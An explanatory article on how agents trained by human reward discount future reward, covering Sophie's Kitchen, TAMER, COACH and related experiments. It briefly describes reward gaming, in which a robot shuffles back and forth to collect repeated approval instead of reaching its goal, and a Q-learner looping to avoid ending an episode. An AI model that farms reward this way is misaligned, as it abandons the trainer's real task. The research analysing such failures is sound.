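# Discounting future human reward and combining it with environment reward

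## Reward, discount factors and episodes

In learning from human reward, a person trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by watching it act and responding with positive or negative signals. The person may press one of two keys, click a mouse or speak. Software turns each signal into a number, and the agent learns how to behave from those numbers. Much of the method's appeal is that people who cannot program can use it to teach a machine. Since the 2000s researchers have tried the method on Tetris, a simulated cooking task, an online text community and physical robots.

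The designer of an agent that learns from human reward must decide how much weight the agent gives to future reward relative to immediate reward. With the wrong weight, the agent can collect a lot of praise and never finish the task. If the task already has its own score, such as lines cleared in Tetris, the designer must also decide how to combine that score with the human reward.

### Reward and return

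This section's terms come from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for making decisions in sequence (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). At each time step, the agent's surroundings, called the environment, are in some state, such as the arrangement of blocks on a Tetris board. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A reward is a number, and a punishment is a negative reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

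Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function R(s, a) that gives the reward for action a in state s, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ (gamma) from 0 to 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

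In most reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function R into the task. Reward from this function is called environment reward, or "MDP reward" in the early papers on human training. When a person gives the reward instead, nobody can write R down beforehand. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), the most thorough study of discounting in this setting, replaces R with a human reward model, Ĥ. The agent learns Ĥ from the trainer's signals and uses it to predict how the trainer would reward a given action in a given state. The rest of the MDP can stay the same, including γ, but a value of γ that suits environment reward may not suit human reward.

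The discount factor sets what delayed reward is worth. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, starting now, its return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. Take a stream of three rewards, 1, 1 and 5, with nothing after them:

| Discount factor | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 + 4.05 | 5.95 |
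| γ = 1 | 1 + 1 + 5 | 7 |

Now suppose the agent could instead have a reward of 2 at once and nothing later, which is worth 2 whatever γ is. An agent with γ = 0 takes the 2, and an agent with γ = 0.9 waits for the 5. The preference switches at about γ = 0.36. Agents that give future reward little weight are myopic, and an agent with γ = 0 is fully myopic because it gives no weight to reward after the present step.

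Two systems with the same discount factor γ can discount future reward at very different rates if their time steps differ in length. At γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a reward one minute away keeps about 55% of its value. At ten steps per second, the same minute contains 600 steps, and the reward keeps only about 0.25%.

The discount factor γ is part of the agent's objective, not a measure of the trainer's patience. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) note in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* that people's discounting fits the curve 1/(1 + kt) better than γ^t, where t is the delay and k varies from person to person.

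### Q-values, and what happens at γ = 0

To choose well, an agent needs to know what each available action will bring. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

The E stands for an average over possible outcomes. An agent that has the right Q-values for the best policy needs no further planning and takes the available action with the highest Q-value.

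Estimating the Q-values is the hard part. Under the best policy, an action's Q-value is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected highest Q-value in the next state. Each estimate therefore depends on other estimates, and an error in one state's values spreads to the states that lead to it. Human training makes this worse because Ĥ changes with every new signal from the trainer, and Knox and Stone point out that it is difficult to behave optimally for a reward function that keeps changing.

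Setting γ to 0 removes the difficulty. Every term after the first vanishes, leaving Q(s, a) = R(s, a), so the reward function is the Q-function and the agent only has to learn to predict the trainer's reward for each action. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples. Each example here is a state and an action, labelled with the reward the trainer gave. TAMER, a framework Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, works this way. Supervised learning is older and better understood than reinforcement learning, and a designer who sets γ to 0 can use its established methods, including tools for choosing between models.

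### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

In an episodic task, the agent makes separate attempts, called episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches an absorbing state, which may be a goal, such as the exit of a maze, or a failure, such as a fall. The next episode starts in a state that does not depend on how the last one ended, and no reward carries over. The agent therefore treats an absorbing state as the end of all reward, positive or negative.

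A continuing task never ends. Reaching the goal leads to further states and rewards, and all later reward, discounted by γ, can count towards the value of the agent's current action. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the return is infinite, and the agent cannot rank policies that all have infinite returns. The usual convention, which Pitis (2019) describes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, is a fixed γ below 1 for continuing tasks and γ = 1 for episodic ones. Pitis adds that this has worked well for tasks with clear objectives, such as games, but that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor suits more general purposes, such as modelling human preferences.

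A fully myopic agent gives no weight to what happens after the present step, so its choices do not depend on whether there are later steps.

Several of the experiments on human reward use an episodic task called mountain car. A simulated car sits in a valley between two hills. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top of the right-hand hill. At each step, the agent observes the car's position and velocity, then accelerates left, accelerates right or coasts. In a widely used public version, Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, the environment reward is −1 for every step, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag on the hill or after 200 steps.

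With γ = 1, the return from that reward of −1 per step is minus the number of steps taken, so the agent gets the highest return by climbing as fast as it can. With γ = 0, every action in every state has a Q-value of −1, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another. A human trainer can approve of the car for backing up the left-hand slope, away from the flag, when that is the right move, which this reward function cannot do.

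### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

So far "doing well" has meant earning a high return, but the trainer has a different goal. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* distinguishes the task objective, which is whatever the trainer is trying to teach, from the agent's learning objective, which is to maximise the discounted sum of human reward. In Tetris, the task objective might be to clear as many lines as possible or to pile the blocks up at the far right. The agent has no access to the task objective. Apart from anything a programmer built in beforehand, it has only the record of its own states and actions and the rewards that came with them.

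An agent can therefore succeed at its learning objective and fail at the task. In an example from Knox and Stone, a trainer wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards every movement in her direction and ignores the rest. If the episode ends when the robot arrives, a robot with a high discount factor may collect more reward by shuffling back and forth in front of her than by arriving, because it is rewarded on each approach. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. The fault lies in the objective that the designer gave the robot, not in the trainer's judgement of individual movements or in the learning algorithm, and a better algorithm would only find the loop sooner.

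This is why experiments in the field need to measure both how much reward the agent collects and how well it does the job, for example how many steps it takes to reach the goal. Researchers normally tell the trainers what to teach so that they can measure task performance. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, define the designer's problem as finding the discount factor for which the policy with the highest return also performs best on the trainer's task. The discount factor is one of the few things the designer can adjust to fix a mismatch, because the trainer determines the reward function. With environment reward, the designer could rewrite the reward function instead.

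### Rewarding the goal or rewarding each step

Raising γ lets an agent act on reward that is several steps away. Suppose a corridor has a goal at one end, where the episode stops, and a trainer gives +1 when the agent enters the goal and no feedback otherwise. The agent is four steps away and knows the corridor's layout. With γ = 0.9, a step towards the goal has a Q-value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A step away from it delays the reward by two steps, so its Q-value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The agent therefore moves towards the goal, and would do so from anywhere in the corridor, even though the trainer rewarded only the last step.

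With γ = 0, both directions are worth nothing until the agent is beside the goal, and it may wander indefinitely before it gets there. With γ = 1, both directions are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to take the shorter route. A different reward function fixes this. In an example from Knox and Stone, the trainer gives 0 for the step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other step. Under this function, the direct route is worth −3 and the detour −5.

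A high γ thus allows the trainer to reward the goal and leave the route to the agent. Knox and Stone expect that the trainer may have less training to do and that the agent may find a better route than any the trainer knows. They also expect that if something later blocks the usual path, the agent can look for another, because the goal keeps its value. This works best when the agent has a model of how its actions change the world and can plan with it.

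At γ = 0, the trainer has to approve each step. Human reward can then express a policy, "do this here, do that there", but not the policy's purpose, and Knox and Stone say that the trainer must "micromanage" the agent. This takes little effort in the corridor. In mountain car, the trainer has to know that the car must rock back and forth, because a person who rewards only movement towards the flag will teach the car to push uselessly against the hill. Approving each step along one route also doesn't help the agent once that route is closed.

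A low γ makes the agent's problem easier but the trainer's harder. Which effect matters more depends on the reward people actually give, and raising γ does not by itself add information about the goal to that reward. A trainer who gives +1 for each step she agrees with and −1 for each step she disagrees with is describing a policy, whatever discount factor the agent uses. Knox and Stone found this a plausible account of what many trainers do, since it matched what participants said about their own methods.

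Knox and Stone argue that designers should fit the discount factor to the reward people naturally give, rather than count on people to adapt their reward to it. They grant that designers can instruct trainers beforehand and that trainers adjust to the agent they are training, but they suggest that some combinations of algorithm and trainer may fail even after instruction and practice.

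## Sophie's Kitchen and other early systems: human reward used as ordinary reward

Most of the early systems that learned from human reward ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms and treated a trainer's signal as if it came from the environment. One of them was Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a person teaches a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built it at the MIT Media Lab to find out how ordinary people use a reward signal and whether they use it as the algorithm assumes. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) describes the game and a first study of 18 trainers. Thomaz and Breazeal published further experiments between 2006 and 2008.

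### The task and the interface

The agent, Sophie, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, the agent must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Many sequences work, and a typical one takes 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters. They end the episode, and the agent starts a new one with everything back on the shelf.

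The game has its own environment reward: −1 for a disaster, and −0.04 in every state other than the goal, to encourage short solutions.

The trainer gives reward by dragging the mouse up to draw a green box, which is positive, or down to draw a red one, which is negative. The size of the box sets the value, from −1 to 1. The trainer can give reward at any time, and the game pauses briefly after each action to leave time for it. In the first study, trainers could also click on an object to mark a reward as about that object. The agent learned from these rewards exactly as it did from the others, since Thomaz and Breazeal included the option only to see how people would use it.

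### Adding the two rewards together

The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimated Q-value for every action in every state and revises one estimate after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the action led to, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. Thomaz and Breazeal used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. The reward r is the sum of the environment reward and any reward the trainer sent, and the algorithm does not record how much came from each.

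Suppose every Q-value is still 0 when the agent picks up the flour and the trainer sends 0.8. Then r is 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.76, and the Q-value of picking up the flour rises to 0.3 × 0.76, or about 0.23. Later the agent turns towards the shelf and arrives in the state from which it picked up the flour, and the trainer sends nothing. The bracket in the formula is now −0.04 + 0.75 × 0.228, or about 0.13, so the trainer's earlier reward for picking up the flour raises the Q-value of turning towards the shelf to about 0.04.

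Adding the rewards directly also has drawbacks. One is that the trainer can easily cancel the pressure towards short solutions without meaning to. A full-sized message is worth 25 times the step penalty. At γ = 0.75, even an endless run of step penalties has a return of only −0.16, which a single small message of 0.2 outweighs.

The trainer's silence can also lower the value of an action the trainer approves of. If the agent picks up the flour a second time and the trainer, already satisfied, sends nothing, then r is −0.04 and the Q-value drops from 0.23 to about 0.15. The algorithm has no model of what the trainer approves of, so it counts a missing message as a human reward of zero. Later methods first learn a model of human reward and then add its weighted predictions. This lets the designer adjust the scale, and the model continues to predict approval when the trainer stops responding.

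The discount factor limits how far back a reward spreads. At γ = 0.75, a reward ten steps away keeps about 6% of its value. In the 28-action solution, a reward of 1 for the last action adds about 0.0004 to the Q-value of the first. The agent chose its actions partly at random, favouring those with higher Q-values, so a difference that small would hardly have affected its behaviour. If the trainer had given no reward until the cake was finished, the agent would have taken a very long time to finish it.

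### How people used the reward signal

Trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The rate rose over the first three quarters of a session, although Thomaz and Breazeal had expected it to fall as people got used to the game. In interviews, many participants said they gave more rewards once they had decided that their feedback was helping. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, reports that all but one of the 18 participants succeeded in teaching the task. On average, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they were not all beginners. Their payment of $5 to $10 depended on how well Sophie could bake alone afterwards, which gave them a reason to try.

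On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. This bias was there from the start, so it did not arise only because the agent improved and earned more praise. Knox and Stone found that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive rewards than negative ones in the first quarter of training, when the agent was doing little right.

Thomaz and Breazeal suggest several reasons for this. People may treat the agent as a social being that needs encouragement, or feel bad about punishing it. A few participants said they believed the agent would learn better from positive feedback. Punishment may also have seemed ineffective. Q-learning lowers the Q-value of a punished action, but the trainer sees no change until the agent returns to the same state, which can take a long time.

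If some of the positive reward is encouragement, adding it to an action's Q-value is a mistake, because the trainer was not judging that action. In a later experiment, Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers a separate way to encourage Sophie. Positive and negative rewards then became more balanced, according to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of their work. The share of rewards that are positive therefore depends partly on the interface.

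A different problem was that many participants used object-specific rewards as guidance, although the instructions had described all these messages as feedback. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Both objects start there, and no sensible route to a cake puts them back there empty, so the trainers were almost certainly telling the agent what to pick up next rather than praising something it had done. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards concerned the last object the agent had used.

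Q-learning credits such a reward to the wrong action. If the agent has just put the flour back on the shelf for no reason and the trainer rewards the bowl, meaning "take this one", the update raises the Q-value of putting the flour back. Lowering γ doesn't fix this, because it changes how the agent weighs the future, not which action receives the reward. *Learning from Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* later redesigned TAMER to accommodate the same habit. The new version accepted feedback on what a robot was about to do as well as on what it had done, so that a person could warn the robot off a harmful action before it happened.

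### Changes to the agent

Thomaz and Breazeal responded by changing how Sophie chose actions. They first gave guidance its own channel, a right-click that drew a yellow square around an object. Before each action, Sophie waited 1.5 seconds for guidance. If any came, the agent chose at random among the actions that involved that object. The green and red boxes still fed the Q-learning update.

Another change made the agent's uncertainty visible. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object of each action it was considering, so a long series of glances meant that several actions had similar Q-values. Trainers adjusted, giving 48% of their guidance when the agent had three or more options, up from 36%.

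The third change dealt with punishment that seemed to have no effect. After a reward below −0.25, the agent reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. It could not undo using one object on another. The negative reward still lowered the Q-value, but the trainer now saw an immediate response.

The table gives averages per trainer from the experiments on guidance and on undoing, each with its own comparison group.

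| Measure | Without guidance | With guidance | Without undo | With undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

Guidance more than halved the number of actions. The undo response cut failures by 37%, but the drop in total actions could be due to chance (p = 0.095). The sizes of the gains can't be compared across the two experiments because their comparison groups were so different, at 816 and 256 actions.

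In all of these experiments, the agent still added human reward to environment reward and used γ = 0.75. The experiments show that interpreting the trainer's intentions better speeds up learning, but they provide no evidence on whether 0.75 was a good discount factor.

### Discount factors in other early systems

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world with hundreds of regular users. *Cobot* (Isbell and Shelton, 2001) reports on five months in which the agent took actions of its own and learned from users' responses. In that time, 254 people gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about a dozen each on average, and it learned the non-trivial preferences of some of them. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gives a fuller account.

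Suay and Chernova (2011) moved Thomaz and Breazeal's combination of feedback and guidance from the screen to a physical robot in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) trained a robot by voice. León and colleagues (2011) combined imitation with feedback given while the robot worked. Pilarski and colleagues (2011) had a person train the controller of a prosthesis that responds to electrical signals from the user's muscles.

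Knox and Stone collected the discount factors of all these systems. The last column is calculated from them.

| System | What the person trained | Type of task | γ | Weight of a reward ten steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isbell and colleagues | Cobot, an agent in an online community | Continuing | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Thomaz and Breazeal | Sophie, a simulated cooking robot | Episodic | 0.75 | 0.06 |
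| Suay and Chernova | A robot, with feedback and guidance | Continuing | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues | A robot, by voice | Episodic | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| León and colleagues | A robot, by imitation and feedback | Continuing | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Pilarski and colleagues | A prosthesis controller | Continuing | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Knox and Stone note that designers who work with environment reward rarely set γ below 0.9, so 0.7 and 0.75 are well below the usual range and 0.9 is at the bottom of it.

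The prosthesis controller was also myopic when measured in seconds, despite its discount factor of 0.99. Its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second (200 steps) away had a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A reward two seconds away had a weight below 0.02.

The controller could not have used a much lower discount factor without some other way to account for the trainer's reaction time. In one of their experiments, Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer's response arrives between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds after the event that prompted it. At 5 milliseconds per step, a delay of 0.3 seconds is 60 steps. A reward that arrives 60 steps late keeps just over half its value at γ = 0.99, but would keep only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of it at Sophie's 0.75. The controller therefore needed much of its apparent planning horizon just to connect a reward with the movement that had earned it.

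### Why the early values were low

Nobody seems to have noticed the pattern until Knox and Stone pointed it out in 2012. It was hard to see because half of the values in the table were unpublished. Knox and Stone got Cobot's discount factor by writing to Isbell, and the discount factors for the voice-trained robot and León and colleagues' robot by writing to Eduardo Morales, who had worked on both.

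Papers that don't report their discount factor give no reason for choosing it. Thomaz and Breazeal do report theirs, but they list it next to the learning rate as a setting of a standard algorithm and don't explain the value. They do explain that they chose Q-learning because it was widely understood, which would make their findings easier to carry over to other algorithms.

The designers had clearer reasons for using human reward at all. In Sophie's Kitchen and with the voice-trained robot, human reward improved on learning from environment reward alone. For Cobot and the prosthesis, writing a suitable reward function was impractical because each user wanted different behaviour and could not be expected to program it. These reasons for involving a person would apply equally well at a high discount factor.

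The argument for a low discount factor came later, from experiments in which Knox and Stone varied γ. TAMER was already using γ = 0 by then. The argument rests on the danger of positive circuits in episodic tasks, so it applies to only two of the six systems in the table, Sophie and the voice-trained robot. The other four had continuing tasks.

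## TAMER: choosing actions by predicted approval alone

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, deliberately set γ to 0. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), chooses the action with the highest predicted human reward, Ĥ. It does not use environment reward, so the trainer alone determines what the agent learns to do. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) applied the framework to Tetris, and *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) extended it to tasks that move too fast for a trainer to judge actions one by one.

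### Why the agent need not look ahead

In many tasks, environment reward gives an agent little information until the end. A typical reward function for chess gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move, so the agent has to work out which moves led to the result. A person who knows the game can judge a move as soon as she sees it. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a trainer who punishes a checkers move that loses no pieces, because she knows it will lead to trouble later.

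The trainer responds within moments, having already taken the later moves into account. Knox and colleagues conclude that human reward is more like a Q-value, which measures an action's long-term value, than a reward for its immediate goodness. They don't assume that trainers calculate discounted sums. The resemblance is also rough, since trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards (Knox and Stone, 2010, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*).

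If human reward resembles a Q-value, an agent that adds up the human reward it expects in future counts the future twice. Take the corridor described earlier, with a goal worth 1, a γ of 0.9 and an agent four steps away. Suppose an ideal trainer rewards each action with exactly its Q-value, which is 0.73 for a step towards the goal and 0.59 for a step away. An agent with γ = 0 compares these two numbers and heads for the goal. An agent that sums human reward at γ = 0.9 compares whole routes:

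| Route | Steps | Discounted human reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 4 | 0.73 | 2.92 |
| One step away, then to the goal | 6 | 0.59 | 3.54 |

This agent prefers the detour, because every extra step earns another payment for the same goal.

TAMER can work with an imperfect trainer. The agent compares only the actions available in its current state, so Ĥ can mispredict the size of a reward as long as it ranks those actions as the trainer would. Knox and colleagues tried predicting reward from the state alone, and the agent learned almost nothing. That approach would have required the trainer to rank all the states against one another.

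The same reasoning led Knox and colleagues to keep human reward separate from environment reward. If a program adds the two together, as in Sophie's Kitchen, the agent can no longer treat the total as a judgement of its last action. The designer also has to decide how large one should be relative to the other. The researchers cited TAMER's success in Tetris as support for these conjectures but had not yet tested them directly.

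### From a key press to an action

At each time step, the program adds up any human reward that has arrived since the previous step. If the total is not zero, it updates Ĥ. The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ in its new state. Unlike the Q-values in Sophie's Kitchen, Ĥ does not change when the trainer sends nothing, because she may have looked away or may be satisfied.

The agent doesn't need to try actions at random, because the trainer's feedback makes it explore. If it does something the trainer dislikes, she punishes it until it predicts more approval for another action and tries that instead. Knox and Stone found this gave enough exploration in both of their tasks, but they note that an agent would need another method to discover good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

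In Tetris, the agent places less than one piece per second, so the trainer can respond to each placement. In Knox and Stone's version of mountain car, a step lasts about 150 milliseconds, and the car has taken several more steps by the time the trainer presses a key. TAMER therefore divides each reward among recent steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was responding to each. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds, and for mountain car they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

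Suppose the trainer presses the positive key just as a time step ends. The window of possible delays is 0.4 seconds long, and each step's credit is the share of the window that it covers:

| Time before the key press | Car's action | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | Accelerate right | None | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | Coast | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | Accelerate left | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
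| 0.45 to 0.60 s | Accelerate left | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. The latest action gets none, because the trainer could not yet have reacted to it.

TAMER then fits Ĥ by regression. For simplicity, suppose the car's position and velocity hardly changed, so that Ĥ needs only one weight for each action, and that the weights start at 0. Accelerating left has a total credit of 0.75 and coasting has 0.25. Ĥ predicts 0 for this mixture and the trainer gave 1, so the error is 1. Each weight changes by the step size times the error times the credit. With a step size of 0.2, the weights become 0.15 for accelerating left, 0.05 for coasting and 0 for accelerating right, so the agent will now accelerate left. If the trainer gives the same reward for the same sequence again, the prediction is 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.125, and the error drops to 0.875. The real agent had many more weights,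 which let Ĥ vary smoothly with position and velocity.

Dividing up credit only matches a reward to an action from the past second, to allow for reaction time, so it is not a form of discounting. Unlike the prosthesis controller, TAMER therefore does not need a high discount factor to account for reaction time, and γ can be 0 however short the time steps are.

### Fast learning, then a plateau

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. They gave reward using two keys. None of them knew how the agent learned. Knox and Stone told the non-technical trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of real training. The agent represented each placement by how it would change 22 features of the board, such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes.

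By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone set this beside published results for agents that learned from environment reward:

| Method | Lines in game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
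| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. The trainers may not have been responsible for the agent's low peak performance. Knox and Stone suspected the learning method, which changed the weights using a constant step size after each signal. They also thought a weighted sum of 22 features might describe an excellent way of playing but not accurately predict a person's reward.

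For mountain car, Knox and Stone ran their own comparison with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Sarsa(λ) learned from the environment reward of −1 per step. They tuned one version for the highest total reward over the first 3 episodes and another for the first 20. Nineteen people each trained TAMER agents for three runs of 20 episodes. The first run was practice.

On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version of Sarsa(λ) throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and did about as well as it afterward. Over the whole run, they took less total time to reach the goal than either version. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

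These comparisons count only games and episodes, so they leave out the trainers' practice and the fifty or more rounds of tuning behind each Sarsa(λ) agent. They also don't isolate the effect of the discount factor, because TAMER and the other algorithms learned from different rewards. The results show that γ = 0 can work with human reward, but not whether a higher value would work better, which was left to later experiments.

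The plateau led Knox and Stone to combine the two kinds of reward. Their 2010 paper describes human reward as rich in information but flawed. Environment reward carries little information at each step but is flawless, because it defines good performance. A trainer could therefore bring an agent to a decent standard quickly, and environment reward could take it further. In their TAMER+RL methods, a person first trains Ĥ, which then guides an agent as it learns from environment reward. Combining the rewards makes sense only if the trainer's goal matches the reward function. TAMER ignores the score, which helps a trainer who wants the Tetris blocks piled up at the far right.

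### Trainers respond to improvement

TAMER's Ĥ is a function of state and action, but Knox and colleagues doubted that a trainer's reward stays fixed enough to be modeled that way. In their example, a person teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall first rewards it for approaching the wall and later only for touching the circle. They also cited Cobot, whose users gave less feedback as it learned their preferences. To account for such changes, they had Ĥ give more weight to recent signals.

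MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) raise a more serious objection in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They argue that whether a trainer rewards or punishes an action depends on what the agent usually does. To test this, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain cells. After each step, participants set a slider from −50 (harshest punishment) to 50 (greatest reward).

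The experimenters scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes, some participants watched the dog walk straight through the forbidden cells, some watched it take a safe but roundabout route, and some watched it take the best route. In the third and last episode, every dog took the roundabout route, so its first step was the same action in the same state for everyone, and only the dog's history differed.

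| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Better | −10.8 | −18 |

No fixed function of state and action can produce both the positive and the negative responses. But only the participants who saw the dog improve differed significantly from the rest. Those who saw it get worse were no harsher than those who saw it repeat a mediocre route. The study is good evidence that trainers reward improvement, but not that they adjust their feedback to the size of every change.

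### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose reading human reward as an advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the agent's current policy, and V^π(s) is its expected return from state s under that policy. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative when it is worse.

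Suppose three actions in some state have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about 1. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, V is about 3, so the middle action's advantage drops to about −1 and the best action's falls from about 2 to about 0. MacGlashan and colleagues use a general version of this argument to explain why a trainer might praise an imperfect action and later punish it, and why praise tapers off as an agent learns. Their own data do not match this exactly, since repeating the usual route has an advantage of 0, but participants gave a dog that did so −18.3 on average.

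The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) changes the agent's policy directly instead of learning to predict reward. Positive feedback makes recent actions more likely and negative feedback makes them less likely. If the feedback is an advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

TAMER treats each signal as a number to predict, so a positive reward can lower its prediction for an action. If Ĥ predicts 5 and the trainer gives 1, the error is −4 and the prediction falls. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. With many rapid rewards, the trainer taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

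In the robot study, COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used techniques that COACH supports, so the study is more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared algorithms in a small grid world in which a program supplied the feedback. Q-learning used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. They ran each combination 99 times.

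| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the goal, penalty for forbidden cells | Learned the task | Could fail | Poor, unless feedback also reached earlier actions |
| Approval of each correct action, plus a reward for the goal | Poor, because it looped to avoid ending the episode | Best | Nearly as good |
| Advantage | Poor for most of training; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

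The 29% may overstate TAMER's weakness. The simplified version in this comparison added each signal to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's algorithm moves its prediction towards the signal. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) also reports that TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback, but that it had done well in other experiments. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) concludes from the grid-world results that convergence depends critically on whether people give the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes.

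### What survives of the case for γ = 0

An advantage is a difference between two returns, so it includes an action's later consequences. If an agent's policy can be improved, switching to the action with the highest advantage in each state will improve it. The agent can therefore account for later consequences without adding up future feedback, and COACH applies no discount factor to human reward. This part of Knox and Stone's argument still holds. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER treats feedback as an action's value under a fixed, ideal policy, whereas COACH treats it as the advantage under the current policy. Under both interpretations, the trainer considers an action's later consequences when giving feedback.

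The argument about counting the future twice is weaker. Suppose the trainer in the corridor compares each step with the best one available, giving 0 for a step towards the goal and 0.59 − 0.73 = −0.14 for a step away. The direct path then totals 0 and the detour −0.14, so even an agent with γ = 0.9 goes straight to the goal. Adding up future feedback does harm when the trainer rewards every acceptable step, and people's feedback tends to be mostly positive, as it was in Sophie's Kitchen.

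Feedback that measures improvement causes a different problem for an agent with a high discount factor. The standard of comparison changes as the agent learns, so Q-values built from old feedback go out of date. This probably explains much of Q-learning's trouble with advantage feedback in the grid world.

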